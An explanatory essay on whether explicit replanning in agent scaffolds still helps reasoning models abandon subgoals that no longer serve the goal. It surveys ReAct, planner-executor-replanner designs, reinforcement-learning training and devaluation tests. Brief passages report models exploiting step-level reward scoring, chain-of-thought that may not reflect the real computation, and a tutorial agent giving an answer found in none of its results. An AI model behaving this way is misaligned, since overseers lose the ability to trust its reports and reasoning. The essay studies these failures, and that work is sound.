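# Whether explicit replanning in agent scaffolds still matters when reasoning models plan internally

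## Agents, scaffolds and reasoning models

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human supervision. The model only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or harness, runs the tools, returns the results to the model and keeps the process going. Any task of more than a few steps needs some kind of plan. In many early agents, the scaffold prompted the model to list the steps before work began. Some scaffolds also used explicit replanning, in which they separately prompted the model during the work to review or rewrite the remaining steps.

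Developers train newer models to reason at length in writing before they answer or act. These reasoning models make and revise plans without a scaffold requiring them to, and many developers have since removed planning steps from their scaffolds. It is unclear whether explicit replanning still prevents agents from working towards a subgoal after the reason for it has gone.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request, its own instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either returns a final message for the user or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output (which most of the literature calls an observation) to the prompt and sends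 the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

The model keeps no memory between these calls. Anything it uses from its earlier work, including any plan and the reasons behind it, must be in the text that the scaffold sends back. The context window limits the length of that text. When a conversation in Codex passes a set size, the software replaces the history with a shorter version, which may omit the reason for a step that the agent began an hour earlier.

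The terms "agent harness" and "scaffold" are not used consistently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as synonyms for the system that lets a model act as an agent, and adds that any test of an agent tests the harness and model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes them, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Because a planning step can involve both, "scaffold" here refers to the two together. A minimal scaffold supplies little more than the loop and some general tools.

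Planning is part of what people mean by an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI which can, among other things, "make plans to achieve goals". The definition doesn't specify which part of the system does the planning, and designs differ on this.

### The image-cache example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a web page load in under two seconds. The agent inspects the page, finds that the images are slow, and adopts the subgoal of building an image cache, which stores prepared copies so the server doesn't have to prepare each image again for every visitor. This subgoal is reasonable, but it takes a fair amount of work, since the agent has to write the cache, connect it to the page, decide when old copies expire, and write tests.

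Midway through the agent's work on the cache, another change cuts the page's load time to 1.6 seconds, which meets the developer's request. The agent can still finish the cache, and it will pass its tests, but it is no longer needed. No error message appears, because nothing is wrong with the cache. To stop in time, the agent has to check the new load time against its reason for starting the cache.

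### ReAct, plan-then-execute and planner-executor-replanner

The oldest of the three common designs puts planning inside the loop. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let a model produce two kinds of output: actions, which affect the outside world, and "thoughts", which only add text to the context for later steps to draw on. A thought might split the goal into parts, note progress or change course after a surprise. In outline:

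```
context = task
repeat:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is a final answer: return it
    observation = run(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
```

Most of the ReAct results came from Google's PaLM-540B, which the researchers used without further training. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, in which people had written out their thoughts alongside their actions. Thoughts and actions strictly alternated in the question-answering examples, while in longer tasks the model could choose when to write a thought. On a text game of household chores and a simulated shopping site, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively. It was weaker on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, with 27.4 percent correct against 29.4 percent for reasoning without tools.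 The researchers labelled a sample of failed HotpotQA runs by hand and attributed 47 percent of ReAct's failures to faulty reasoning, which included runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

After a ReAct agent measures the page at 1.6 seconds, that number stays in its context. The agent may well use it in its next thought, but nothing in the loop requires it to. Each call produces the next action, and after a dozen steps of building a cache, the obvious next action is to keep building it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) makes a related criticism, that an agent planning one step at a time lacks a view of the whole task.

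Plan-then-execute was an answer to that complaint. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) introduced a version of it in a widely used software framework for building agents:

```
plan = planner(task)
for step in plan:
    result = executor(step)
return result
```

The planner is a language model that writes the list of steps. The executor is a small ReAct-style agent that receives one step as its objective and works out which tools to use. LangChain's developers noted at the time that their planner ran only once, at the start, and listed revisiting the plan as future work. The following year, LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) gave three reasons to plan explicitly. The large model need not run after every action, smaller and cheaper models can carry out the steps, and the planner has to think through the entire task before anything happens. Only the last reason concerns the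 quality of the plan. The cost argument persists in *As Expected?* (2026), which criticizes ReAct because every action needs a new round of reasoning over an ever longer context.

With a fixed plan, the agent in the example finishes the cache. The executor has no basis for rejecting the plan, because its objective is to finish the cache and its input may not include the two-second target.

Some versions do replan, but not when it would help in this example. *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) describes a replanning prompt that comes after execution is complete, when the cache already exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) outlines a version that replans if execution fails, but nothing fails in the example.

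The planner-executor-replanner design reviews the remaining plan after every step. Working code for it appears in LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute*, an undated tutorial, and comes down to this:

```
plan = planner(task)
done = []
repeat:
    step = first step of plan
    result = executor(plan, step)
    done = done + (step, result)
    output = replanner(task, plan, done)
    if output is an answer: return it
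    plan = output
```

The replanner is a separate call to a language model. Its prompt contains the objective, the current plan, the steps so far with their results, and an instruction to keep only steps that "still NEED to be done". Of the three designs, this is the only one in which the software makes the model consider whether the image cache is still needed. Once a step's result shows 1.6 seconds, that figure and the two-second target are both in the same short prompt, and the model has to write out what remains to be done.

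The code limits what this achieves in two ways. The replanner works from reported results, so if someone else's change made the page faster and no step measured it, nothing in the prompt indicates that the cache is no longer needed. The replanner also runs only after a step finishes, so if the plan lists "build the image cache" as a single step, the executor builds the whole cache before any replanning happens.

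Forcing an agent to review its plan does not guarantee a good review, either. LangChain's tutorial shows an agent trying to find the home town of the tennis player who won the 2024 Australian Open. The first step identifies Jannik Sinner. The next five fail to find his home town, and after each of the first four failures the replanner schedules another look at much the same profile pages. It then ends the run with an answer, Innichen in Italy, that appears in none of the recorded results. The run used 2024 models, which are weak by present standards, but the loop would have had the same structure with better ones. Builders usually add a crude stopping rule. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025), which describes an agent of this type for engineers who diagnose faulty chips, sets a limit of 15 steps.

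### What a reasoning model is

All three designs date from a time when developers had to prompt models to reason step by step. They could include a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out, or add a phrase such as "think step by step", a trick that Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces to a May 2022 paper. Researchers call the resulting text a chain of thought. The prompt changes what the model writes in that response but doesn't change the model itself.

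A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out extended reasoning before it answers or acts. During this training, the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and the training algorithm makes the kind of reasoning behind those successes more likely. Developers don't need to show the model what good reasoning looks like. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), rewards for correct final answers were enough to produce backtracking, self-questioning and the exploration of alternative solutions.

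OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, the first well-known model of this kind, and said it had learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one was not working. On the 2024 papers of a hard American school mathematics contest, o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt per problem, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that all major general-purpose models now also undergo reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

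The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a riddle to illustrate the difference between models with and without reasoning: what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned? The model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then explains line by line why that fits. The reasoning model works through the lines first, compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answers "coffee bean". Both responses contain a step-by-step explanation, but the first model's explanation comes after its answer and so can't change it.

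Training models to reason moves work from an agent's scaffold into the model. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with six language-model modules, including separate modules for breaking down the task, proposing actions, watching for errors and predicting an action's results. The paper represents a reasoning model as a single module. Such a model can run in the same simple loop as a 2022 ReAct agent, without examples of reasoning in the prompt, and may still check its progress and change its plan. Because no code in the loop triggers these steps, taking them at the right moment depends on the model.

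### Where a plan can sit

"The agent's plan" can mean something in the scaffold, the model's written reasoning, or the model's internal numbers. In the scaffold, a plan is ordinary text, such as a list the planner wrote, a file in the project folder, or a passage in the prompt. People and programs can read it, and a replanner can rewrite it. Scaffolds that don't require planning can still provide a place to store a plan. For example, Codex gives its model a tool named `update_plan` that records a task plan, and the model can choose to call it like any other tool.

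In written reasoning, a plan is a few sentences in a long text, such as a remark that the images are slow and a cache should come first. The model can revise it in the next paragraph without changing a plan file. Outsiders often cannot read the full text. OpenAI chose to show users of o1 a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and Bolin describes the same practice in an agent. Codex receives a short summary and an encrypted block, and returns the block with the next request so that the model can continue from reasoning that the user's machine cannot decode. Even the complete text may be a poor guide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the reasoning a ReAct agent writes need not faithfully explain the computation behind its actions.

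That computation takes place in the model's weights and activations. Weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from task to task. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights as it processes a particular text. A habit of adding a cache whenever someone asks for a faster page would be stored in the weights. At a given step, the activations might encode the intention to continue with the cache, whether or not the model states it.

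A survey by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) has a compact way of writing this down. It splits an agent's behaviour at each step into two factors:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history, z the reasoning and a the action. The formula gives the probability of a particular piece of reasoning and the action that follows it, where the action depends on both the reasoning and the history. The survey's definition of z includes "latent plans" that the model may or may not put into words. So the reasoning behind another hour of work on the cache may be a paragraph that anyone could check, or it may never appear as text.

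There is less evidence about plans in activations than about plans in the other two places. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler components, to sort the kinds of reasoning in such models. Recognising a kind of reasoning in activations falls far short of identifying a specific plan, such as a plan to build a cache, or the cache's intended purpose.

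If the measurement is 1.6 seconds when the image cache is half built, a planner-executor-replanner scaffold makes the model write out what still needs doing. This requires that a step has reported the measurement and that the cache is split into more than one step. A reasoning model in a minimal scaffold gets the measurement but no such instruction. It is unclear whether it would drop the cache as reliably as it would under a forced review, and, if it carried on, whether the developer could find out that it was still following the old plan before the finished cache arrived.

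## Obsolete means and what it takes to drop one

The half-built image cache is an obsolete means: a subgoal or step that an agent is still pursuing although it no longer serves the goal the agent adopted it for. More exactly, the agent took the step up for the sake of a goal, is still working on it, and either no longer has that goal or could now reach it at least as well without the rest of the work. This can come about in four ways:

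- The goal changes. The developer stops caring about speed and asks for a page that uses less memory.
- The goal is already met. Another change brings the load time down to 1.6 seconds.
- The step no longer leads to the goal. The developer moves the images to an outside service, so requests for them never reach the server where the cache sits.
- A better route appears. The hosting company adds a setting that shrinks images automatically, and switching it on takes a minute.

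Researchers building agents from explicit logical rules dealt with most of this list before language models existed. In *Handling Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance require an agent to drop a subgoal when its parent goal is achieved, becomes impossible or is dropped. Their agent records each subgoal together with its parent, as in "build the cache and get the page under two seconds". The agent can delete the subgoal and keep the parent, but deleting the parent deletes both. A language-model agent has no such record unless the scaffold or the model creates one. The only link between the cache and the two-second target may be one sentence in its context.

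Recognizing a better route requires a further distinction, between valid and optimal plans, which Fritz and McIlraith draw in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*. A plan is valid if the agent can carry out every remaining action and the goal holds at the end. It is optimal if no other valid plan is preferable. When the hosting company adds its setting, the plan to finish the cache stays valid but is no longer optimal. The plan also stays valid when the page reaches 1.6 seconds, because the agent can still carry out every step and the page will still be fast enough afterwards, so a reviewer who checks only that the plan will work will approve it. Fritz and McIlraith describe a monitoring procedure, which generalizes one from 1972, that avoids this mistake by stopping if the goal already holds. Otherwise, it continues from the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps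 would succeed, skipping any steps that have become unnecessary.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the page already loads in 1.6 seconds, but the agent keeps building the cache because traffic may double next month. If the developer wants the page to stay under two seconds in busy periods too, the cache still serves the goal, and one measurement on a quiet afternoon isn't enough to show that the goal has been met. If the developer only wanted the page to meet the target today, the agent is keeping the step for a new goal, which may be sensible but which the developer hasn't chosen. An agent could defend almost any leftover step as insurance after the fact, so it is reasonable to require it to name the event it is insuring against and weigh the likely benefit against the remaining work.

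An agent can keep an option open without pursuing it. In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of priority. The PhD conflicts with being rich, so the agent sets that goal aside without deleting it, and takes it up again after going bankrupt. Similarly, an agent that saves the half-written cache and stops working on it has no obsolete means, whatever happens to traffic later.

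Some useless steps in a plan are hard to recognize because they depend on one another. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) discusses a toy problem in which a robot arm has to put block B on block A. One plan begins by needlessly picking up block C and stacking it on block D. The plan still works if both actions are removed, but removing only one breaks it, because the arm can't stack C without first picking it up and can't pick up B while holding C. Checking a plan for every removable group of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for all large plans.

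The cache can end up in the same position. Once the agent has routed the page's images through unfinished code, the page is broken until the agent finishes the cache or removes it, so each remaining step looks necessary. The reviewer has to compare finishing the cache with undoing all of its steps, counting the effort of undoing them but not the effort already spent. If finishing the cache would take one more step and removing it would take ten, finishing is the quicker way to get a working page, and the last step isn't obsolete.

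Under this definition, a means can be obsolete without the agent knowing it. If a colleague's change makes the page fast and nobody measures it, the cache is obsolete, even though the agent's reasoning is not at fault. The definition also excludes steps that were useless from the start. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the door from a small maze but left its key, and their agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. The key was never useful in those runs, so the agent was distracted by something that looked like a subgoal.

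### Revaluation and repair

Agents change their plans for two different reasons. In repair, an agent changes its plan because a step has failed, without asking whether the step is still worth doing. In revaluation, it asks whether a step still serves the goal, given what it now knows.

*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, gives the example of a hungry cat that first repairs its plan and then drops it. The cat knows there is food on a table and plans to reach it by way of a chair. It jumps onto the chair, but someone moves the chair out of range of the table, so the cat repairs its plan with a new route along a shelf. On the shelf it finds other food, gives up on the table and eats. It dropped the plan because its goal had always been food and it now had some, even though the route to the table still worked.

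An agent building the image cache makes repairs when something fails. If a command returns an error, it corrects the code, and if a test shows that old copies never expire, it fixes that too. These failures concern whether the cache works, while the 1.6-second figure concerns whether anyone needs it. A successful step doesn't trigger repair, and in most loops the agent simply goes on to the next one. A more capable agent may therefore finish something useless with fewer interruptions. An error might prompt it to reconsider the whole plan, but only by luck, because the error is unrelated to the reason for stopping.

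Winikoff and colleagues build revaluation into the notation for a goal, Goal(s, P, f), where s is the condition the agent wants to bring about, P is a set of plans for doing so, and f is a condition under which the agent should give up. Many agent platforms of the time stored only P, so their agents could not check whether a goal had already been met. The proposed system monitors s and f throughout, and this check takes precedence over every other rule. As soon as the agent believes s is true, the system abandons the current plan, even midway through a step.

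For the web page, s is "load time under two seconds", and a short script could test it after every command without a language model. Few requests are that precise. If the developer had asked for a page that feels fast, the agent's model would usually have to judge whether 1.6 seconds is good enough.

### The outcome-devaluation test

An observer can test whether an agent revalues its steps by making a step's result less valuable and seeing whether the agent stops taking that step. Psychologists have long used this method on animals. While a rat wants food, an observer can't tell whether it presses a lever to get the food or because the lever has come to trigger pressing automatically.

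Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. In a later test where pressing produced nothing, the first group pressed less than the control group. Later checks showed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

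Withholding the food during the test matters because, if pressing had delivered the disliked food, the rats could have learned from experience to stop. Without the food, a rat can stop only by combining two things it already knows: that pressing brings this food and that it no longer wants it.

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan explain why rats sometimes fail the test. An animal can choose an action by working through its likely consequences, in which case a change in the food's value affects the choice at once. It can also rely on a stored value that sums up how rewarding the action has been in the past. That value contains no information about the food, so it changes only with new experience. Moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, while extensively trained rats carry on. But rats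 that had learned two actions for two different foods still responded to devaluation after extensive training.

Drummond and Niv (2024) describe a related test, which breaks the connection between the action and the food without changing the food's value. The two tests match two ways the cache can become obsolete. Feeding a rat until it is full is like getting the page under two seconds by other means, while disconnecting the lever is like moving the images to a service the cache can't reach.

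A developer could run the first test on copies of an agent that is halfway through building the cache. One copy measures a load time of 1.6 seconds and another measures 3.1 seconds, with everything else the same. A third also measures 3.1 seconds, but an unrelated figure, such as the test suite's running time, improves. An agent that revalues should stop only in the first case. If it also stops in the third, that would suggest that any improvement makes it stop, which the control rats were used to rule out. The developer must not tell the agent that the cache is now unnecessary, because the agent has to reach that conclusion itself.

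Carrying on with an obsolete step can have causes other than habit, as research on people has shown. In earlier studies, many participants kept working for a food they had just eaten their fill of, and some researchers concluded that they had formed habits after a single day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead, making an action that had earned money lose it, and analysed 107 students after one or three days of training. Most students adjusted their behaviour, and the amount of training made no difference. Habit-like behaviour was more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions about what had lost its value. An agent that finishes the cache may likewise have overlooked the new measurement, or may believe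 that the developer wants a cache anyway. The tester needs to check for this in each run, because an average over many runs can hide it.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of the test for language-model agents. It would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards, one briefly and one at length, make one of the rewards worthless, and then test both copies without feedback. They caution that behaviour alone would be weak evidence, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways and a model's training data includes descriptions of how habits work. Their design therefore also tests whether the agent has learned which response earns which reward and, if researchers can isolate an internal pathway from cue to response, suppresses it. The behavioural result is enough for a developer who only wants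 unneeded work to stop, but the cause matters if the developer wants to know whether the agent will also stop in untested situations.

### Four conditions for protection

For a review to protect an agent from obsolete means, four conditions have to hold, whether a scaffold module does the reviewing or the model does it in its own reasoning:

1. Something prompts the review while there is still work to save.
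2. The original goal is available to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer works out the link from step to goal afresh.
4. The verdict changes what the agent does.

A scaffold can guarantee that a model is prompted to review its plan, while internal reasoning includes a review only if the model starts one. Older agent research treats the timing of reviews as a separate design choice. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge describe an agent loop in which a separate function decides, at each pass, whether to reconsider the agent's intentions. "Bold" agents never reconsider until they have finished their current plan, and "cautious" agents do so at every opportunity. Reconsidering takes time and is useful only if it changes the intentions. In a simulated environment, an agent that decided when to reconsider as it ran did better than agents with fixed policies. This favours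 internal reasoning in principle, since a model can also decide when to reconsider. But the simulated agent calculated the value of reconsidering from known statistics about how its environment changes, which Schut and Wooldridge admit is a demanding assumption.

The goal is easy to lose in either arrangement. A module that receives only the current subgoal can judge only progress on the cache. A model reasoning in a long session may have the request far back in its context, or may be working from a summary such as "improve page speed with an image cache". That summary drops the threshold and makes the means part of the goal. A module given the same summary has the same problem.

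Working out again whether the cache serves the target means comparing the latest measurement with the target and asking what the finished cache would add. A reviewer can easily skip this, because the plan or the earlier reasoning already contains an argument for the cache that was correct when the model wrote it. The reviewer can instead repeat that argument in a fluent paragraph about slow images, which is the language-model counterpart of acting on a stored value. A scaffold can require a review that quotes the target and the latest measurement, but it can't ensure that the model's judgement draws on them.

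Once a step has been judged obsolete, a separate replanning module is usually better than the model's internal planning at getting it dropped. In the planner-executor-replanner design, the executor never receives a step that the replanner has removed. If the module only adds a comment to the context, however, the model may ignore it. A model may also fail to act on its own reasoning. For example, if its history is full of work on a cache, it may keep building the cache even after writing a sentence saying that the cache is no longer needed.

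Explicit replanning therefore has its clearest advantages in starting a review and enforcing the result. A language model makes the judgement in between, with or without explicit replanning.

### How long an obsolete step survives

The first condition determines how often reviews take place, and the other three determine how often a review succeeds. Suppose that a review happens every k steps and detects an obsolete step with probability d. If the step is equally likely to become obsolete at any point between two reviews, the next review is k/2 steps away on average. The agent needs 1/d reviews on average to detect the problem, so there are 1/d − 1 failed reviews before the successful one, and each adds another k steps:

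mean delay = k/2 + k(1/d − 1) = k(1/d − 1/2)

Using invented numbers, let k = 5 and d = 0.8. The mean delay is 5 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 3.75 steps. Perfect detection would reduce it to 2.5 steps, while reviewing after every step with the same imperfect detection would reduce it to 0.75. More frequent reviews can therefore shorten the delay more than perfect detection does, though this calculation ignores the resources that reviews use and the damage from wrongly dropping a useful step. The formula also measures delay in steps, so a delay of 0.75 steps may still take most of a day if the steps are long.

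Plan-monitoring theory has long allowed for checks that wrongly report that all is well. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* includes the probability of this error among the quantities needed to decide when monitoring is worthwhile. The formula above also assumes that every review has the same chance of catching an obsolete step, even if earlier reviews missed it. Suppose instead that 80 percent of obsolete steps are easy for the reviewer to catch and 20 percent are impossible, for instance because the load time never reaches its prompt. The first review still catches 80 percent. The easy cases last 2.5 steps on average, but in the impossible ones the agent finishes the cache no matter how many reviews there are.

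### Shared misses

The same question arises when a developer adds a replanning module to a model that already reviews its own plans. As a second illustration, take 100 obsolete steps, of which the model's internal reasoning misses 20 and the module, tested separately, also misses 20. If the misses are independent, the module misses a fifth of the 20 that got past the internal reasoning, which leaves 4 uncaught. If the module misses exactly the same steps as the internal reasoning, all 20 remain and the module adds nothing. If it catches half of them, 10 remain. In general:

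uncaught = obsolete steps × P(reasoning misses) × P(module misses, given that reasoning missed)

Only the last factor measures what the module contributes, and a developer can't infer it from the module's overall accuracy. To estimate it, the developer has to give both reviewers the same obsolete steps and count how many they both miss.

A module that runs on the same model as the agent is likely to miss the same things. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a model's output depends on its weights, its context and a random choice among the options that these leave open. Misses can come from any of the three. If the agent missed the load time by chance, a second call may well catch it, though asking the agent again might work just as well. If the agent missed it because of a long history of building the cache, a module with a short, fresh prompt has a real advantage. That advantage shrinks if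 the prompt relies on the agent's own progress reports, which may describe the cache as essential.

A fresh prompt won't fix oversights that come from the model's weights. If training has taught the model that slow pages need caches, or that it should finish every task on a list, it will tend to make the same judgement when reviewing the work as it did when building it. A separate evaluator agent running on a different model might judge differently, but similar training could have given it similar habits, and it too can judge only the evidence it receives.

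Better reasoning models leave less for a module to catch. If a new model misses only 5 of 100 obsolete steps, a module can catch at most those 5. Those 5 are likely to be unusually difficult, so a module that catches 80 percent of obsolete steps overall may catch far fewer than 4 of them.

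## How reasoning models learn to plan and revise

In a minimal scaffold, whether a reasoning model drops an obsolete step depends largely on what its training rewarded.

### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. The researchers started from a model that predicts text and repeated four steps:

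1. Give the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition mathematics problem, and ask for reasoning first and an answer second.
2. Sample 16 responses to the same question.
3. Score each response by fixed rules, for a correct answer and for the required format. Nothing scores the content of the reasoning.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

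The last step uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each response an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm applies this advantage to the whole response. If a correct response tried a method, hit a contradiction and switched to another, the switch becomes more likely along with everything else in the response. Over thousands of questions, the effects of accidental features tend to cancel out, while habits that often lead to correct answers are reinforced. Backtracking can become more common in this way even though no rule rewards it. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage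 is zero, so none of them is reinforced over the others.

R1-Zero's score on the mathematics contest that OpenAI had used to evaluate o1 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at about that point, which may explain some of the spike.

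Counting such words is a poor way to measure revision. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer. More than 90 percent of the later reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and in most cases under 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of that confirmation was appropriate, because many first answers were correct. But *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, fixed only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five fixes concerned formatting. These results suggest that a model can write what looks like a review without reworking the problem, though they don't rule out useful backtracking before the first answer.

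### Which behaviours training can strengthen

Reinforcement learning needs existing behavior to reinforce. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After training, Qwen got about 60 percent correct and Llama 30 percent.

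The researchers traced the difference to four behaviours that Qwen showed more often than Llama before training: checking intermediate results, abandoning failing approaches, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. When they fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, whereas filler text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35 percent.

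In models that had seen examples of all four behaviours, training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. Gandhi and colleagues expect the task to strongly influence which behaviours survive. Qwen's checks also became harder to see. Early in training it remarked, for example, that 8 × 35 was too high, but later it tried one solution after another without comment.

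*Beyond Pipelines*, a survey by Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), describes this kind of training as the driving force behind a shift from "pipeline-based" to "model-native" agents. In a pipeline-based agent, outside software decides how the model's output becomes an action, which the survey writes as a = f_pipeline(π_θ), where π_θ is the model's behaviour. A model-native agent's behaviour is the model's own behaviour, written as π_agent ≡ π_θ. This second formula is an idealization, because even a minimal scaffold runs the tools and may shorten the history that the model sees.

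The survey's case for reinforcement learning starts from a shortage of data. Text on the internet contains many questions and answers but few complete records of the steps between them. The chance of answer a to question q depends on both the reasoning R that a model tends to write and the answers that this reasoning leads to:

P(a | q) = Σ_R P(R | q) × P(a | R, q)

Reinforcement learning changes both factors by training the model on reasoning it generates itself. Developers also tried rewarding individual steps, but Sang and colleagues report a move away from this because a good step is hard to define, labels are expensive, and models learn to exploit the scoring. Rewarding only the outcome, however, gives a useless step in a successful attempt the same credit as a useful one.

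### Reasoning between tool calls

A mathematics problem supplies all its information at the start, whereas an agent learns more with every tool result. To revise its plan after each result, the model has to reason between tool calls, not only before its first action. In the image-cache example, the agent could drop the cache as soon as it measured the new load time, without waiting for a scheduled replanner.

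A model that can revise its plan after every step may still not review it each time. Suppose the model reasons after every step but both considers whether the cache is still needed and judges correctly only one time in five. By the delay formula given earlier, an unneeded cache then remains for 1 × (5 − 0.5) = 4.5 steps on average. With a forced review every five steps that catches 80 percent of obsolete means, the average is shorter, at 3.75 steps.

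ReAct used examples in the prompt to get models to reason between actions. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes agentic reinforcement learning as training in which the model makes tool calls, observes the results, and earns rewards for the whole task or for parts of the process. This training therefore also shapes the reasoning between calls.

In *RubricEM*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained one such agent, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long research reports. After every tool result, the model compares its evidence with its plan and with criteria it wrote at the start, decides whether to keep searching, and can rewrite the plan. It averaged 55.5 across four benchmarks, the highest score among the open models compared.

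Li and colleagues trained this habit into their model deliberately, rather than letting it emerge from outcome reward. They prompted a larger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, to work in four stages (plan, research, review and answer), discarded the runs that broke the format, and fine-tuned their model on the rest. They then applied 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning, with a separate judge model scoring each stage. The model now carries out the review itself, but its developers designed the review stage much as they would have designed a replanning module.

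Other researchers also doubt that outcome reward is enough for agents. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome often limits an agent's ability to fix intermediate errors. *DeepTool* (2026) therefore rewards individual actions and inserts disturbances into its training examples to teach self-correction.

Outcome reward can discourage agents from using the tools they need to discover a reason to revise their plans. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a small model trained with ReTool, an existing method, became more accurate on its training problems but increasingly answered without tools. A method designed to assign credit more carefully kept tool use high and scored better on held-out problems.

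### Learning when to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat the timing of plans as something a model can learn. At each step, their agent either keeps its existing plan or writes a new one, and then acts. The benefit of a new plan is the "planning advantage":

A_plan = E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)]

Here c is the agent's context, V is the reward it can expect from then on, and E averages over the new plans it might write. The cost has three parts:

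C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The drawbacks of planning, C_plan, are the text the agent generates, the time it takes, and the instability caused by changing course too often. Instability grows with the frequency of planning and shrinks as plans get better. Planning is worthwhile when its benefit, A_plan, exceeds C_plan, which becomes more likely as a plan ages or after a surprise. The agent never calculates either quantity. Training is meant to make its decisions approximate this comparison by rewarding success and, optionally, penalizing the text it generates for plans.

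Most of the experiments used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The agent reads a text description of its surroundings, gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights off creatures. It earns rewards for 22 achievements, and collecting a diamond is among the hardest.

The researchers first tested Llama-3.3-70B without further training, having it plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. They then trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. In the first, it imitated 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had written a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. A comparison model imitated the same actions with the plans removed. In the second stage, the researchers trained both models with reinforcement learning on Crafter's rewards. They also skipped the first stage for some models to see the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

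| Model and training | When it plans | Score (maximum 1) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no further training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no further training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no further training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation only | Model decides | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
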